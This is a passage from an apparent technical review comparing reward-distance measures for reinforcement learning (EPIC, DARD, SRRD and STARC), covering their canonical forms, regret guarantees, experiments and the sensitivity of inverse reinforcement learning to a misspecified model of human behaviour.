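| Term | Shaping it contributes | Are the transitions possible? |
|---|---|---|
| R(s, a, s') | γΦ(s') − Φ(s) | Yes |
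| γR(s', A, S'') | γ²Φ(S'') − γΦ(s') | Yes |
| −R(s, A, S') | Φ(s) − γΦ(S') | Yes |
| −γR(S', A, S'') | γΦ(S') − γ²Φ(S'') | Not always |

The middle column adds up to zero only because the last term leads from S' to S'', although the model predicted S'' as a successor of s'. Suppose the robot in the corridor moved from room 5 to room 6. S' is then room 4 or 6, and S'' is room 5 or 7. Three of the four combinations are possible moves, but the jump from 4 to 7 is not. DARD therefore still queries some impossible transitions, but never a jump of more than three rooms, whereas EPIC queries jumps of up to 99.

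The shaping terms cancel for any choice of next states, so a faulty transition model cannot make two rewards look different if they differ only by shaping.

### Tests in two environments

The researchers tested DARD in Bouncing Balls, where an agent must reach a goal while avoiding moving balls, and in the robot-arm task Reacher. They measured the distance between each of several rewards and the true reward, and trained a policy on each. They ran the whole process, starting with data collection, with five seeds. The table gives the distances, multiplied by 1,000, for the coverage distribution produced by random actions.

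| Reward | Balls: DARD | Balls: EPIC | Balls: true return | Reacher: DARD | Reacher: EPIC | Reacher: true return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 9.61 | 0 | 0 | 82.4 |
| Shaped | 0 | 0 | 12.0 | 0 | 0 | 78.4 |
| Shaped, with noise on impossible transitions | 0 | 642 | 12.2 | 0 | 529 | 83.4 |
| Regression on shuffled transitions | 12.3 | 14.4 | 11.9 | 30.9 | 27.3 | 80.4 |
| Regression on real transitions | 28.4 | 690 | 12.0 | 49.7 | 182 | 82.3 |
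| Preference comparisons | 110 | 697 | 10.8 | 63.5 | 165 | 32.8 |

In Bouncing Balls, the reward learned by regression on real transitions led to a good policy, but its EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.69, about the same as for an uncorrelated reward. The row above shows that the training data caused this. When the researchers trained the same kind of network on transitions made by randomly combining states, which are the ones EPIC uses, the distance fell to 0.014. A team could rarely train a reward this way, because nobody can demonstrate or label impossible transitions.

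In Reacher, the EPIC distance to the true reward was slightly smaller for the preference-based reward than for the regression reward (165 to 182), although the policy trained on the preference-based reward earned less than half as much. The standard errors were about 4 and 11, so EPIC failed to distinguish the two rewards but did not clearly reverse their order. DARD ordered them correctly, with distances of 63.5 for the preference-based reward and 49.7 for the regression reward, and standard errors of about 2. With expert coverage, DARD was again correct (251 to 184), while EPIC again gave nearly equal distances (170 to 175).

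This evidence is limited. Each environment has only two learned rewards of a kind a team could obtain in practice. In Reacher, a difference of 0.014 in DARD accompanied a drop in return from 82 to 33, so the size of a DARD distance is a poor guide to the difference in return. DARD's distance of 0 for the noisy reward probably means that the program used to identify impossible transitions accepted the small jumps in the last term, so that row does not test them.

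The researchers also designed both tasks with the two methods' weaknesses in mind. They gave the Bouncing Balls reward network squared distances between consecutive states as inputs, which become extreme when an agent appears to jump across the scene. In Reacher, they added a bonus for reaching the goal and lengthened the time steps so that neighbouring transitions would have clearly different rewards.

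A broader test in Reacher used 128 rewards with random weights on distance, effort and reaching the goal. Small DARD distances were generally associated with high returns. Some rewards close to the true one still led to poor policies, because they gave so little feedback away from the goal that training took too long. In these cases the rollout method gives a false negative, and the small DARD distance is correct.

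### Errors in the transition model

For the results in the table, DARD used a constant-velocity model for the balls and the simulator itself for Reacher. Replacing these with trained neural networks hardly changed the distances under random coverage. In Reacher, for example, they became 46.6 for regression and 63.4 for preferences. DARD predicts only one step at a time, so prediction errors do not build up.

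The exception was Reacher with expert coverage, where the two distances fell from 184 and 251 to 143 and 210. In this data the arm was usually close to the target. The network overestimated how far the arm moved, so it often predicted that the tip was clearly outside the bonus zone, where rewards are easier to get right. The distances still ranked the two rewards correctly, but made both look better than they were.

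A model may also miss rare events. The paper's example is a driving model that never predicts a collision. Two rewards that differ only on collisions may then have a distance of zero. If the coverage data contain collisions, DARD still detects the difference, because its formula includes the recorded transition itself. An evaluator should therefore add rare but important events to the coverage data rather than rely on the model to produce them.

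### Smooth rewards and short time steps

DARD compares each transition with its neighbours, so it works badly if all the neighbours have nearly the same reward. Suppose a robot moves about a centimetre per step, and the true reward is minus its distance to the goal in metres, with a standard deviation of 0.3 across the room. DARD's transformation leaves only local differences of around 0.01. If the learned reward has random errors of 0.01, the Pearson distance between the true and learned rewards is 0.02 before the transformation and about 0.38 after it. With steps five times as long, the distance after the transformation falls to about 0.10.

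The paper reports the same pattern in PointMaze. For a reward learned by regression, DARD gave distances of 0.195 with random coverage and 0.480 with expert coverage, compared with 0.015 and 0.034 for EPIC. With time steps five times longer, DARD's distances fell to 0.016 and 0.048. In the original maze, the policy trained on the learned reward scored −8.02, worse than the −4.73 of one trained on the true reward, so part of the larger distance may be justified. But because DARD depends on the length of a time step, its values from different environments are not comparable.

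PointMaze also suits EPIC unusually well. Its true reward does not depend on the next state, and rewards learned from it tend not to either, so impossible next states do little harm. EPIC's good results on PointMaze are therefore weak evidence that it works well on tasks where the reward depends on the next state.

### Impossible transitions can still count

DARD does not always treat two rewards as equivalent when they agree on every possible transition, although the DARD paper says it does if the transition model is exact. *STARC* points out that DARD's transformation removes potential shaping but not next-state redistribution, which includes any change to the reward of an impossible transition.

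Three rooms in a row are enough for a counterexample. A robot moves left or right, and stays in place if it hits an end wall. The true reward is 1 for any step that ends in room 3. The learned reward is the same, except that it gives 9 for a jump from room 1 to room 3, which the robot cannot make. The table uses γ = 0.5 and equally likely actions.

| Transition | Both rewards | True reward after DARD | Learned reward after DARD |
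|---|---|---|---|
| 1 → 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 → 2 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 2 → 1 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 → 3 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 3 → 2 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 3 → 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

For the step from 1 to 2, S' is room 1 or 2 and S'' is room 1 or 3, so one of the four combinations is the impossible jump. The average in the last term is (0 + 9 + 0 + 1)/4 = 2.5 for the learned reward and 0.5 for the true one. Multiplied by γ, this lowers the canonical value by 1.

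If the six transitions are equally common, the DARD distance is 0.53, even though every policy earns the same return under both rewards. EPIC gives 0.48, so DARD has no advantage here. Its advantage depends on the learned reward being much more accurate for small impossible jumps than for large ones. This is plausible for a smooth network in a physical environment, but not for a table of values or a task with discrete symbols.

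### If the dynamics change

DARD achieves its accuracy by assuming that the environment will behave the same way at deployment as it did during the comparison. Suppose a learned reward matches the courier robot's true reward on every transition that is possible in the original building, but gives −5 instead of 10 for taking stairs straight to the office, which is impossible there. DARD never evaluates that transition, so it gives a distance of 0. The renovation described earlier makes the transition possible, but a robot trained on the learned reward would still take the lift. EPIC includes the transition in its averages, so it gives a distance above 0.

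The DARD paper concedes that, if the dynamics are unknown, it may be reasonable to treat rewards as different when their values differ only on such transitions.

If the evaluator knows what will change, a better option is to rerun DARD with a model of the new environment and add the new transitions to the coverage data. This would reveal the error in the courier example.

### Rewards that exist only in a log

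*Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) addresses the case where the evaluator has only a batch of recorded transitions with their rewards. Even a large batch covers few of the transitions that EPIC needs. A ten-by-ten grid has at least 10,000 combinations of state, action and next state, but an agent that moves one square at a time can produce at most 400 of them.

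The usual sample formula divides the sum of the rewards in the batch by the number of transitions in a complete batch, so each missing reward counts as 0. For example, if a state has eight possible next states and the log has rewards for only two of them, both equal to 5, the estimated average is 10/8 = 1.25 instead of 5, and the shaping no longer cancels.

Nyanhongo and colleagues measured the effect in a simulation with eight states and one action. Every transition had a reward of 1, plus shaping from random potentials between −20 and 20. The correct canonical value is 0 whatever the shaping. They canonicalised the same transition in 1,000 such simulations.

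| Share of transitions missing | Standard deviation of EPIC's canonical value |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| About 33% | 2.84 |
| About 77% | 7.36 |

At the highest level of missing data, the error was typically several times the size of the original reward. DARD and SRRD varied less.

### The added terms in SRRD

SRRD builds its averages from the next states that appear in the log. For a recorded transition from s to s', it uses six sets of states:

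- S₁ contains the states that follow s', and S₅ those that follow S₁.
- S₂ contains the states that follow s, except those that end an episode, and S₆ those that follow S₂.
- S₃ contains every state in which a recorded transition starts, and S₄ every state in which one ends.

Replacing the sets in EPIC's formula with these gives

R(s, a, s') + E[γR(s', A, S₁) − R(s, A, S₂) − γR(S₃, A, S₄)].

This removes the potentials of s and s' but leaves an average of

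γ²Φ(S₁) − γΦ(S₂) + γΦ(S₃) − γ²Φ(S₄).

A transition that starts in a state x contributes −Φ(x), so a reward for leaving each set can cancel that set's potential. The four added terms are

γ²R(S₁, A, S₅) − γR(S₂, A, S₆) + γR(S₃, A, S₆) − γ²R(S₄, A, S₅).

They introduce new potentials at their destinations, but these cancel in pairs because S₁ and S₄ lead to the same set with opposite signs, and so do S₂ and S₃.

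Many rewards are missing from the last two added terms because the destinations are not the usual successors of the starting states. Some are always present, though, because every state in S₂ also belongs to S₃, so the recorded steps from S₂ to S₆ also appear in the term for S₃. The same is true of S₁ and S₄.

The other terms also have gaps, because the sample formula pairs every state in one set with every state in the other. In the corridor of 100 rooms, if s' is room 6, S₁ consists of rooms 5 and 7, and S₅ of rooms 4, 6 and 8. The jumps from 5 to 8 and from 7 to 4 are impossible, so two of the six pairs will be missing from the log, however long it is.

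### What the proofs establish

Nyanhongo and colleagues prove limits on how much shaping can remain after canonicalisation, relative to the largest value the canonical reward could have. If M is the largest absolute potential and Z the largest absolute reward, the limits are M/(3Z) for SRRD, 2M/(3Z) for DARD and M/Z for EPIC.

These limits are a weak argument for SRRD. The proof allows the same worst-case amount of leftover shaping, 2M, for all three methods. The ranking comes from dividing it by 6Z, 3Z and 2Z, which reflect how many terms each formula still has. Nyanhongo and colleagues acknowledge that the methods may not perform in this order in practice. The proof also assumes that hardly any rewards are missing from the terms that follow the usual direction of movement, and the corridor example violates this assumption.

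An intermediate step in the proof gives a better reason to prefer SRRD. The worst-case leftover is (γ² + γ³)M for SRRD, (γ + γ²)M for DARD and (1 + γ)M for EPIC. With γ = 0.7, the discount used in the experiments on missing data, these are 0.83M, 1.19M and 1.7M. The advantage disappears as γ approaches 1.

Nyanhongo and colleagues also derive a regret bound for SRRD of the same form as EPIC's, with a factor of 32 instead of 16 because the canonical form has eight terms instead of four. STARC notes that the DARD paper derives no such bound. SRRD's proof assumes that S₃ and S₄ have the same distribution. Logs of short episodes often violate this assumption, since a starting state may never appear as a next state and a final state never begins a transition. The assumption fails even in the ten-state example that Nyanhongo and colleagues use to illustrate the sets.

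### Experiments with missing transitions

Nyanhongo and colleagues tested SRRD by comparing samples from a reward with samples from a shaped version of it, for which the correct distance is 0. They used a 20-by-20 grid and a simplified Bouncing Balls task, varied the number of recorded runs from 1 to 2,000, and averaged over 200 trials. SRRD approached 0 with fewer runs than DARD, and DARD generally needed fewer than EPIC. When the agent could only move to adjacent squares, EPIC did barely better than Pearson distance without canonicalisation.

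Dividing by the number of rewards recorded, instead of the number expected, generally improved all three methods when data were sparse, though SRRD still performed best. Estimating the missing rewards with a regression model helped when the reward was a simple function of the state and action, but made results worse when it was irregular. When the researchers added random noise of up to five times the largest reward, all the methods did about as badly as the plain Pearson distance.

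A method can do well on these tests by giving small distances, so they cannot show whether it also separates rewards that really differ. Another experiment tested this by classifying agents. Each agent produced several sets of runs, and each set yielded a reward, either through IRL or from a written rule. A program then predicted which agent an unlabelled reward came from by finding the labelled rewards closest to it. The table gives the average accuracy over seven domains, including StarCraft II, robot manipulation and hospital records.

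| Source of the rewards | Plain Pearson distance | EPIC | DARD | SRRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written rules or game scores | 63.9% | 65.4% | 66.1% | 70.9% |
| Maximum entropy IRL | 63.9% | 67.2% | 67.0% | 70.4% |
| AIRL | 71.3% | 73.7% | 74.1% | 77.2% |
| Preferential-trajectory IRL | 69.9% | 73.1% | 72.8% | 76.0% |

SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of the 28 combinations of domain and reward source, and than DARD in 24. The gain is consistent but modest. Two rewards inferred from the same agent may share the same mistakes, and recognising those mistakes can raise the classifier's accuracy, so this accuracy does not measure whether a reward is right. The experiments did not include training policies on these rewards, so there is no evidence yet that a smaller SRRD distance predicts a higher true return.

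A smaller experiment gives more cause for concern. The researchers used AIRL to learn a reward on a 15-by-15 grid and compared shaped samples of that reward. The distance should have been 0, but SRRD gave between 0.56 and 0.64, depending on which policy had collected the data, and about 0.58 even when the sample contained every possible transition. These errors are very large, since uncorrelated rewards have a distance of 0.71. EPIC and DARD did worse, at 0.63 to 0.70. Combinations that no log can contain, like those in the corridor, are a likely cause.

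### Choosing a distance

**If the dynamics may change**, EPIC is the better choice, with its state distribution limited to states the agent could plausibly reach at deployment. An evaluator can check how much the learned reward's values on impossible transitions affect the distance by replacing them with random numbers and calculating the distance again.

DARD is preferable for learned rewards if the dynamics are fixed and a good transition model exists. The evaluator should first check that the true reward differs between neighbouring transitions by more than the learned reward's typical error. The DARD paper also suggests using the distance after deployment, when a team retrains a reward on new data. The team can measure how far the new reward is from the previous one and inspect the cases where they differ before switching.

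**If only logged rewards are available**, SRRD is the most promising of the three, but it needs a calibration run. The evaluator adds shaping with a known potential to the logged true rewards, then measures the distance between the original and shaped rewards. This distance should be 0, so any higher value is error. If the distance is close to 0.6, as in the 15-by-15 grid, the log is unsuitable for this kind of comparison.

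SRRD also depends on states recurring in the log, because otherwise the sets of successors are nearly empty. With continuous states, the evaluator has to group similar states first, and should repeat the calculation with coarser and finer groups. SRRD is also slower than EPIC. With batches of 100 transitions and 100 state–action pairs, it needs about a million reward values, compared with about 10,000 for EPIC. Nyanhongo and colleagues still consider it much less computationally demanding than STARC, which requires estimating the value of states under a policy.

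## Distances that bound the loss from both sides: STARC

EPIC can give a tiny distance between two rewards that disagree about everything the agent controls. Suppose an environment has two states, x and y, and two actions, a₁ and a₂, and either action leads to x or y with equal probability. Reward R₁ gives 10 for arriving in x and −10 for arriving in y, plus 1 for choosing a₁ and −1 for choosing a₂. R₂ flips the signs of only the action terms, and R₃ flips the signs of only the arrival terms.

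| | R₁ | R₂ | R₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁, arrive in x | 11 | 9 | −9 |
| a₁, arrive in y | −9 | −11 | 11 |
| a₂, arrive in x | 9 | 11 | −11 |
| a₂, arrive in y | −11 | −9 | 9 |
| Expected reward of a₁ | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Expected reward of a₂ | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| EPIC distance from R₁ | 0 | 0.10 | 0.995 |

Where the agent arrives is random and doesn't depend on its action, so only the action terms affect the ranking of policies. R₂ ranks all policies in the opposite order to R₁. With γ = 0.9, an agent trained on R₂ always chooses a₂ and has an expected return of −10 under R₁, the worst possible, while the best policy has an expected return of 10. Yet under uniform coverage the EPIC distance between R₁ and R₂ is 0.10, and it falls to 0.01 if the arrival terms are 100 instead of 10. R₃ ranks all policies as R₁ does, but its EPIC distance from R₁ is close to the maximum.

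Both errors come from next-state redistribution, which EPIC doesn't remove. The arrival terms dominate the correlation although they make no difference to any policy.

EPIC's regret bound still holds here, because it multiplies the distance by the root-mean-square size of the true reward. If the arrival terms are ±M, that size is √(M² + 1) and the distance is 1/√(M² + 1), so their product is always 1. With equally likely starting states, the bound is 320 for every M, while the actual regret is 20. The distance can therefore shrink towards zero while the regret stays at its maximum. The *STARC* paper makes this its main criticism of EPIC, because how much a given regret matters depends on its size relative to the gap between the best and worst policies, which is 20 here for every M.

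EPIC can also assign a large distance to two rewards that rank policies the same way in every environment. Suppose one reward is nonzero only for action a₁ in state x, where it is 1 if the agent stays in x and 0.1 if it moves to y. A second reward swaps these two values. Whatever the transition probabilities between x and y, both rewards favour policies that choose a₁ in x as often and as early as possible. With γ = 0.5 and uniform distributions, their EPIC distance is 0.74, which is larger than the distance between uncorrelated rewards.

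### How STARC standardises a reward

STARC stands for standardised reward comparison. It is a family of distances, all with the same three steps:

1. Canonicalise both rewards, so that any two rewards that differ only by potential shaping and next-state redistribution become identical.
2. Normalise each canonical reward by dividing it by its size. A canonical reward of zero stays as it is.
3. Measure the distance between the results.

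A STARC distance is d(R, R̂) = m(c(R)/n(c(R)), c(R̂)/n(c(R̂))), where c is the canonical form, n measures size and m measures distance. The canonical form must be linear in the reward. The evaluator can use the L2 norm, the L1 norm (the sum of absolute values) or many other norms for n and m.

The easiest canonical form to estimate is value-adjusted levelling (VAL). The evaluator picks any policy π, for example one that acts at random, and uses it for both rewards. If V(s) is the expected return from state s under π and the reward in question, then

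c(R)(s, a) = E[R(s, a, S') + γV(S')] − V(s),

with S' drawn from the environment's transition probabilities. This is how much the agent gains by taking action a once and then following π, compared with following π all along. Averaging over S' removes next-state redistribution. Shaping with a potential Φ lowers every V(s) by Φ(s), which cancels the terms it adds to the reward.

In the opening example, a random policy has a value of 0 in both states under all three rewards. VAL therefore gives 1 for a₁ and −1 for a₂ under R₁ and R₃, and the reverse under R₂. After normalisation with the L2 norm, distances range from 0 to 2, and halving them gives the same scale as EPIC. The halved STARC distance from R₁ is 1 for R₂ and 0 for R₃. If π always chooses a₁ instead, the canonical values for a₁ and a₂ become 0 and −2 under R₁ and 0 and 2 under R₂, but the distance between R₁ and R₂ is still 1.

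VAL also gives the expected result for the three courier rewards, with π choosing between lift and stairs by a coin toss:

| | True reward | Shaped | Redistributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the corridor | 10 | −10 | 10 |
| Value of the depot | 9.25 | 7.25 | 9.25 |
| VAL, lift | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| VAL, stairs | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| VAL, walk to the office | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| VAL after the repair, lift | 0.45 | 0.45 | −3.55 |
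| VAL after the repair, stairs | −0.45 | −0.45 | 3.55 |

In the original building, all three rewards have the same canonical form, so the distances between them are 0. After the repair, which lets the lift reach the office nine times in ten, the redistributed reward has the maximum distance of 1 from the true one. VAL never evaluates the impossible jump, so it also gives a distance of 0 in the three-room example, where DARD gave 0.53.

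The *STARC* paper suggests that the value function could come from a different environment, chosen to make the calculation easy. This is safe for shaping but not for redistribution. Suppose the evaluator computes V in an environment where both actions always lead to x. With γ = 0.9, a random policy then has a value of 100 under R₁ and −100 under R₃, and the computed distance between these two equivalent rewards is 0.995, the same error as EPIC's. The value function should come from the environment in which the comparison has to hold.

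Another canonical form is the reward with the smallest L2 norm among those that differ from the original only by shaping and redistribution. It is unique and convenient for proofs, but computing it takes too long for most practical evaluations.

### Upper and lower limits on regret

The expected value difference compares only the optimal policies. STARC's guarantees concern worst-case regret, the largest loss in true reward that can result from replacing any policy with one that scores at least as high under the learned reward.

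In the earlier example, where places A, B and C have true values of 10, 8 and 0 and learned values of 10, 0 and 8, the expected value difference is 0. But a policy that goes to A 80% of the time and to B otherwise has a true return of 9.6 and a learned return of 8. Always going to C also has a learned return of 8, but a true return of 0. Switching from the first policy to the second therefore loses 9.6 out of a possible 10 in true return, while the learned return stays the same.

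Let G(π) be a policy's expected return under the true reward R, Ĝ(π) its expected return under the learned reward R̂, and W the gap between the highest and lowest G of any policy. A distance d is **sound** if there is a constant U such that, for every pair of rewards and every pair of policies with Ĝ(π₂) ≥ Ĝ(π₁),

G(π₁) − G(π₂) ≤ U × W × d(R, R̂).

A small distance then guarantees that no change the learned reward approves of can cost much. A distance is **complete** if there is also a positive constant L such that, for every pair of rewards, some pair of policies with Ĝ(π₂) ≥ Ĝ(π₁) satisfies

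G(π₁) − G(π₂) ≥ L × W × d(R, R̂).

A large distance therefore always reflects a possible loss. The definition also requires the distance to be 0 if each reward gives all policies the same value. Every STARC distance is sound and complete, and is 0 exactly when the two rewards rank all policies identically.

EPIC has neither property. The opening example rules out any finite U, because the loss stays at W while the distance goes to zero. R₁ and R₃ rule out any positive L, because their distance is positive but no policy change that keeps or raises return under one can lower it under the other.

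Gleave and colleagues argued against a lower bound on regret in arbitrary environments. STARC avoids their objection by fixing the transition probabilities first. In their example, where the agent's actions have no effect and rewards depend only on states, both canonical rewards are zero, so the distance between them is also zero.

A policy's expected return is the sum of the rewards on all transitions, each weighted by the discounted number of times the policy makes that transition. Differences between two rewards can change how they rank policies only in directions in which these weights can vary. In an environment with 32 states and 4 actions, a reward assigns values to 4,096 possible transitions, but canonicalisation leaves only 32 × 3 = 96 independent numbers. STARC distances essentially measure the angle between two rewards in this smaller space. Rewards that point the same way rank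 policies identically, and the largest loss that optimising one can cause under the other grows with the angle between them.

### What the constants hide

Any two distances that are both sound and complete are bilipschitz equivalent, meaning each is at most a fixed multiple of the other. If d₁ is complete with constant L₁ and d₂ is sound with constant U₂, then L₁ × W × d₁ ≤ worst-case regret ≤ U₂ × W × d₂, so d₁ is at most U₂/L₁ times d₂. The same argument works in the other direction. The STARC paper concludes that nobody should expect to improve on STARC substantially.

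That conclusion is too strong for an evaluator comparing two particular rewards. Equivalent distances are 0 for the same pairs of rewards, and if one distance shrinks to zero over a series of rewards, so does the other. But they can differ in which of two imperfect rewards they place closer to the true one, and the constants depend on the environment and may be very large.

For example, suppose an agent chooses between a good and a bad action at every step. Each step has a one-in-a-million chance of being in a rare state, and otherwise the agent is in an ordinary state. The true reward for the good action is 1 in the ordinary state and 1,000 in the rare one, and the bad action gets −1 and −1,000. A learned reward matches the true reward in the rare state but swaps the two actions' rewards in the ordinary state. An agent trained on this learned reward chooses wrongly almost every time and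 loses 99.9% of the possible return. Yet the STARC distance, using VAL with a random policy and unweighted L2 norms, is 0.001.

This resembles EPIC's failure, except that it has a limit. If the rare reward grows far beyond a million, the rare state dominates the true return, and the learned reward is right about that state, so the small distance becomes correct. With EPIC, the small distance stays wrong however large M gets. But a limit of about one in a million gives no practical protection.

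STARC also allows weighted norms, as long as every weight is positive. Weighting each state by how often it occurs raises the distance in this example from 0.001 to 0.71. The choice of norm therefore deserves as much attention as the choice of coverage distribution in EPIC.

### Tests in random environments

The largest experiment in the *STARC* paper compared 223 measures, including regret itself. The researchers combined six ways of canonicalising a reward (or leaving it as it was) with various norms for normalisation and distance. They generated 192 random environments with 32 states, 4 actions and γ = 0.95. In each environment, they drew 16 pairs of random rewards and moved from one reward in each pair to the other in 16 equal steps, because two independently drawn rewards are nearly always far apart. This gave 49,152 comparisons.

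For each comparison, they took the optimal policy for one reward and measured its regret under the other, in both directions, as a share of the possible return. The table shows how strongly the distances correlated with the average of these two regrets. The last column gives the worst result among combinations that included a normalisation step.

| Canonical form | L2 norm for both steps | Best combination | Worst combination |
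|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.618 | 0.633 | −0.048 |
| EPIC | 0.778 | 0.830 | 0.052 |
| DARD | 0.782 | 0.861 | 0.095 |
| Value function, shaping only | 0.782 | 0.876 | −0.044 |
| VAL | 0.856 | 0.873 | 0.707 |

With L2 norms, as in the original versions of EPIC and DARD, VAL clearly did best. With L1 norms, its correlation rose to 0.873. VAL was less sensitive to the choice of norm and outperformed EPIC's canonical form in 40 of the 42 combinations. But its correlations still ranged from 0.707 to 0.873 across distances that are all bilipschitz equivalent, so the theorem leaves open a choice that affects how well the distance works.

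The best combinations for EPIC and DARD used norms that weight each transition by its probability, which gives impossible transitions almost no weight. The highest correlation came from combining such a norm with a form that removes only shaping. Much of VAL's advantage may therefore come from ignoring impossible transitions, and less of it from removing redistribution.

The test also favoured VAL. An action could typically lead to only about five of the 32 states, but the researchers drew a separate random reward for every transition, including the impossible ones. They then gave EPIC uniform coverage of all these transitions, whereas Gleave and colleagues recommend covering plausible ones. None of the rewards came from human behaviour or a learning algorithm, so the experiment doesn't establish how well VAL ranks learned rewards.

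### Reacher: a correct ranking with wrong distances

In large environments, the evaluator has to estimate the value function, usually with a neural network. The researchers tried this in the robot-arm task Reacher, comparing four handmade rewards with the original. They used VAL with a random policy and L2 norms, without halving the result.

| Reward | Estimated distance | Correct or expected distance |
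|---|---|---|
| Original with potential shaping | 0.90 | 0 |
| Original plus a second, less important target | 1.26 | Small |
| Random | 1.38 | About 1.41 |
| Negative of the original | 1.71 | 2 |

The order is right, but the values are far off. The researchers suggest that errors raise the estimates because the calculation adds absolute values, but this does not explain why the estimate for the negative reward is too low. Independent errors in the two canonical rewards would explain both results, because they weaken any correlation and so move every distance towards √2 ≈ 1.41, the distance between unrelated rewards. The estimates for the shaped and negative rewards correspond to correlations of about 0.60 and −0.46, instead of 1 and −1.

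An evaluator should therefore include two control rewards in each run, a shaped copy of the true reward and its negative. If the shaped copy's estimated distance from the true reward is 0.90, a learned reward at 0.95 may be almost perfect. If the estimates for the two controls are close together, the measurement is too noisy to be useful.

If a simulator can restart from any state, the evaluator can avoid much of the noise by recording runs of the fixed policy from each sampled state and its next state, then adding up both rewards along the same runs. Shaping then cancels within each run, even if the estimated values are imprecise, except for a remainder that shrinks as the run gets longer. With γ = 0.99, the remainder after 1,000 steps is about 0.004% of the final state's potential.

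### Costs and open questions

Nyanhongo and colleagues, who developed SRRD, object to the computation VAL requires, since it needs an estimated value function for each reward. The STARC paper says this takes little computation because the policy stays fixed, so there is no need to search for a better one. Estimating the value of a random policy is much easier than the training run that the rollout method requires, but someone with only a log of recorded rewards and no simulator may not be able to do it well.

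Another limitation is that the proofs assume finitely many states and actions. They rely on the fact that all norms on a finite list of numbers are equivalent up to a constant, which is not true of functions on a continuous space. An evaluator can still compute the distance for a robot arm, as in the Reacher experiment, but has no proof that it limits regret there.

STARC also depends on the transition probabilities. The researchers do not regard this as a serious limitation, since VAL needs only samples from the environment. An evaluator who cares about a different environment can sample from that one instead, if someone can build or simulate it before deployment. An evaluator who expects several possible changes can compute the distance under each and report the largest. If nobody can say what may change, EPIC is still the better choice, despite its weaker guarantee.

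The researchers describe worst-case regret as a fairly strong criterion. In the example of A, B and C, the STARC distance is 0.76 on the halved scale, larger than for two unrelated rewards, although an agent trained on the learned reward does exactly the right thing. A team can reasonably ignore this result if it will train to convergence and can be sure that A stays reachable, but not if it may stop training early.

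### When the model of the human is slightly wrong

A distance with these guarantees can also be used to prove how far IRL can go wrong when its model of human behaviour is inaccurate. Skalse and Abate (2024) do this in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, using a STARC distance on the halved scale. In their setup, a person behaves according to one model, while the algorithm assumes another and returns a reward that fits the behaviour perfectly under that model. They call the assumed model ε-robust if the learned reward is always within ε of the person's true reward. The definition also requires that the assumed model can account for everything the person does, and that any two rewards that produce the same behaviour under it are within ε of each other.

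EPIC would be useless for this test, because even a correct model would fail it. The standard models predict the same behaviour for rewards that differ only by redistribution, and the EPIC distance between two such rewards can be arbitrarily close to 1, as it is for R₁ and R₃.

Skalse and Abate show that a wrong Boltzmann-rational or causal entropy model is tolerable if and only if the person behaves as the model predicts for some reward within ε of the true one. Very small mistakes can violate this condition.

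Suppose the courier robot's human operator discounts with γ = 0.90 and is Boltzmann-rational with β = 2, so the operator takes the lift in 73% of runs. The algorithm assumes γ = 0.91 and infers the reward in the last column.

| | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Depot, lift, office | 10 | 10.05 |
| Depot, lift, corridor | 0 | 910.05 |
| Depot, stairs, corridor | 0 | 910 |
| Corridor, walk, office | 10 | −990 |
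| Lift and stairs, γ = 0.91 | 9.55 and 9.1 | 9.6 and 9.1 |
| Lift and stairs, γ = 0.90 | 9.5 and 9 | 14.55 and 19 |

Under the assumed discount, γ = 0.91, the learned reward gives the lift a value 0.5 higher than the stairs and predicts exactly the 73% that the algorithm observed. Under the operator's actual discount, γ = 0.90, it gives the stairs a value 4.45 higher than the lift. The ranking changes because the learned reward contains a potential of 1,000 for the corridor, which cancels only at γ = 0.91. At γ = 0.90, a hundredth of it is left over, and the stairs gain more from this because they lead to the corridor twice as often as the lift does.

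Skalse and Abate prove that the same can happen wherever actions have any effect on what happens next. If the assumed discount differs at all from the real one, no standard model is ε-robust for any ε below 0.5. A distance of 0.5 is a very large error, though they overstate it when they describe such rewards as nearly unrelated. By their formula, it corresponds to a correlation of 0.5, and unrelated rewards are 0.71 apart.

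The same limit applies to a mistake about the transition probabilities. If the algorithm's model sends the lift straight to the office half the time, the algorithm cannot detect an extra −100 for reaching the office by lift and +100 for ending up in the corridor. If the lift actually reaches the office 51% of the time, these terms lower the expected reward by 2 points per ride, enough to make the stairs look better. In a grid example, Skalse and Abate construct two rewards that are identical if the agent's moves sometimes slip sideways and exact opposites if they never do.

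A third result concerns small errors in the observed behaviour, such as those from recording only a limited number of runs. In the opening example, suppose the action terms are 0.01 instead of 1. A Boltzmann-rational person with β = 2 then chooses a₁ in 51% of cases under R₁ and in 49% under R₂. With 100 recorded choices, the standard error is 5 percentage points, so the data hardly distinguish two rewards that rank all policies in opposite order. Requiring a minimum size for the rewards would not exclude this pair, because the arrival terms make both rewards large, but requiring a minimum size for the canonical reward would.

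All these results describe what is possible rather than what is typical. In the courier example, the preference reverses only if the corridor's potential exceeds 110, more than ten times the largest true reward, and an algorithm that prefers small or simple rewards would be unlikely to choose such a reward. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that a single contrived reward is enough to violate their definition, and suggest restricting the analysis to plausible rewards, which helps only if the true reward is among them.

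Chan and colleagues (2021), cited in Skalse and Abate's longer study of IRL, experimented with many models of human behaviour from psychology. They found that a wrong model can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that the error shrinks as the model becomes more accurate. This is more encouraging than the theorems, which allow a large error for any mistake about the discount, however small.

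Many tests of IRL would miss this problem because the simulated demonstrator follows exactly the model that the algorithm assumes. To detect it, an evaluator can generate demonstrations with a slightly different discount, or in an environment that behaves slightly differently from the one given to the algorithm, and measure how much the learned reward changes. If changing the discount from 0.90 to 0.91 reverses important decisions, the method is unlikely to work with people, whose discount rates researchers can estimate only roughly.

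### Measuring error over a set of rewards

Some recent methods, including the one in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026), return the whole set of rewards that fit the behaviour. Judging such a method requires a distance between sets. A common choice is the Hausdorff distance, which is the largest distance from any reward in either set to the closest reward in the other set.

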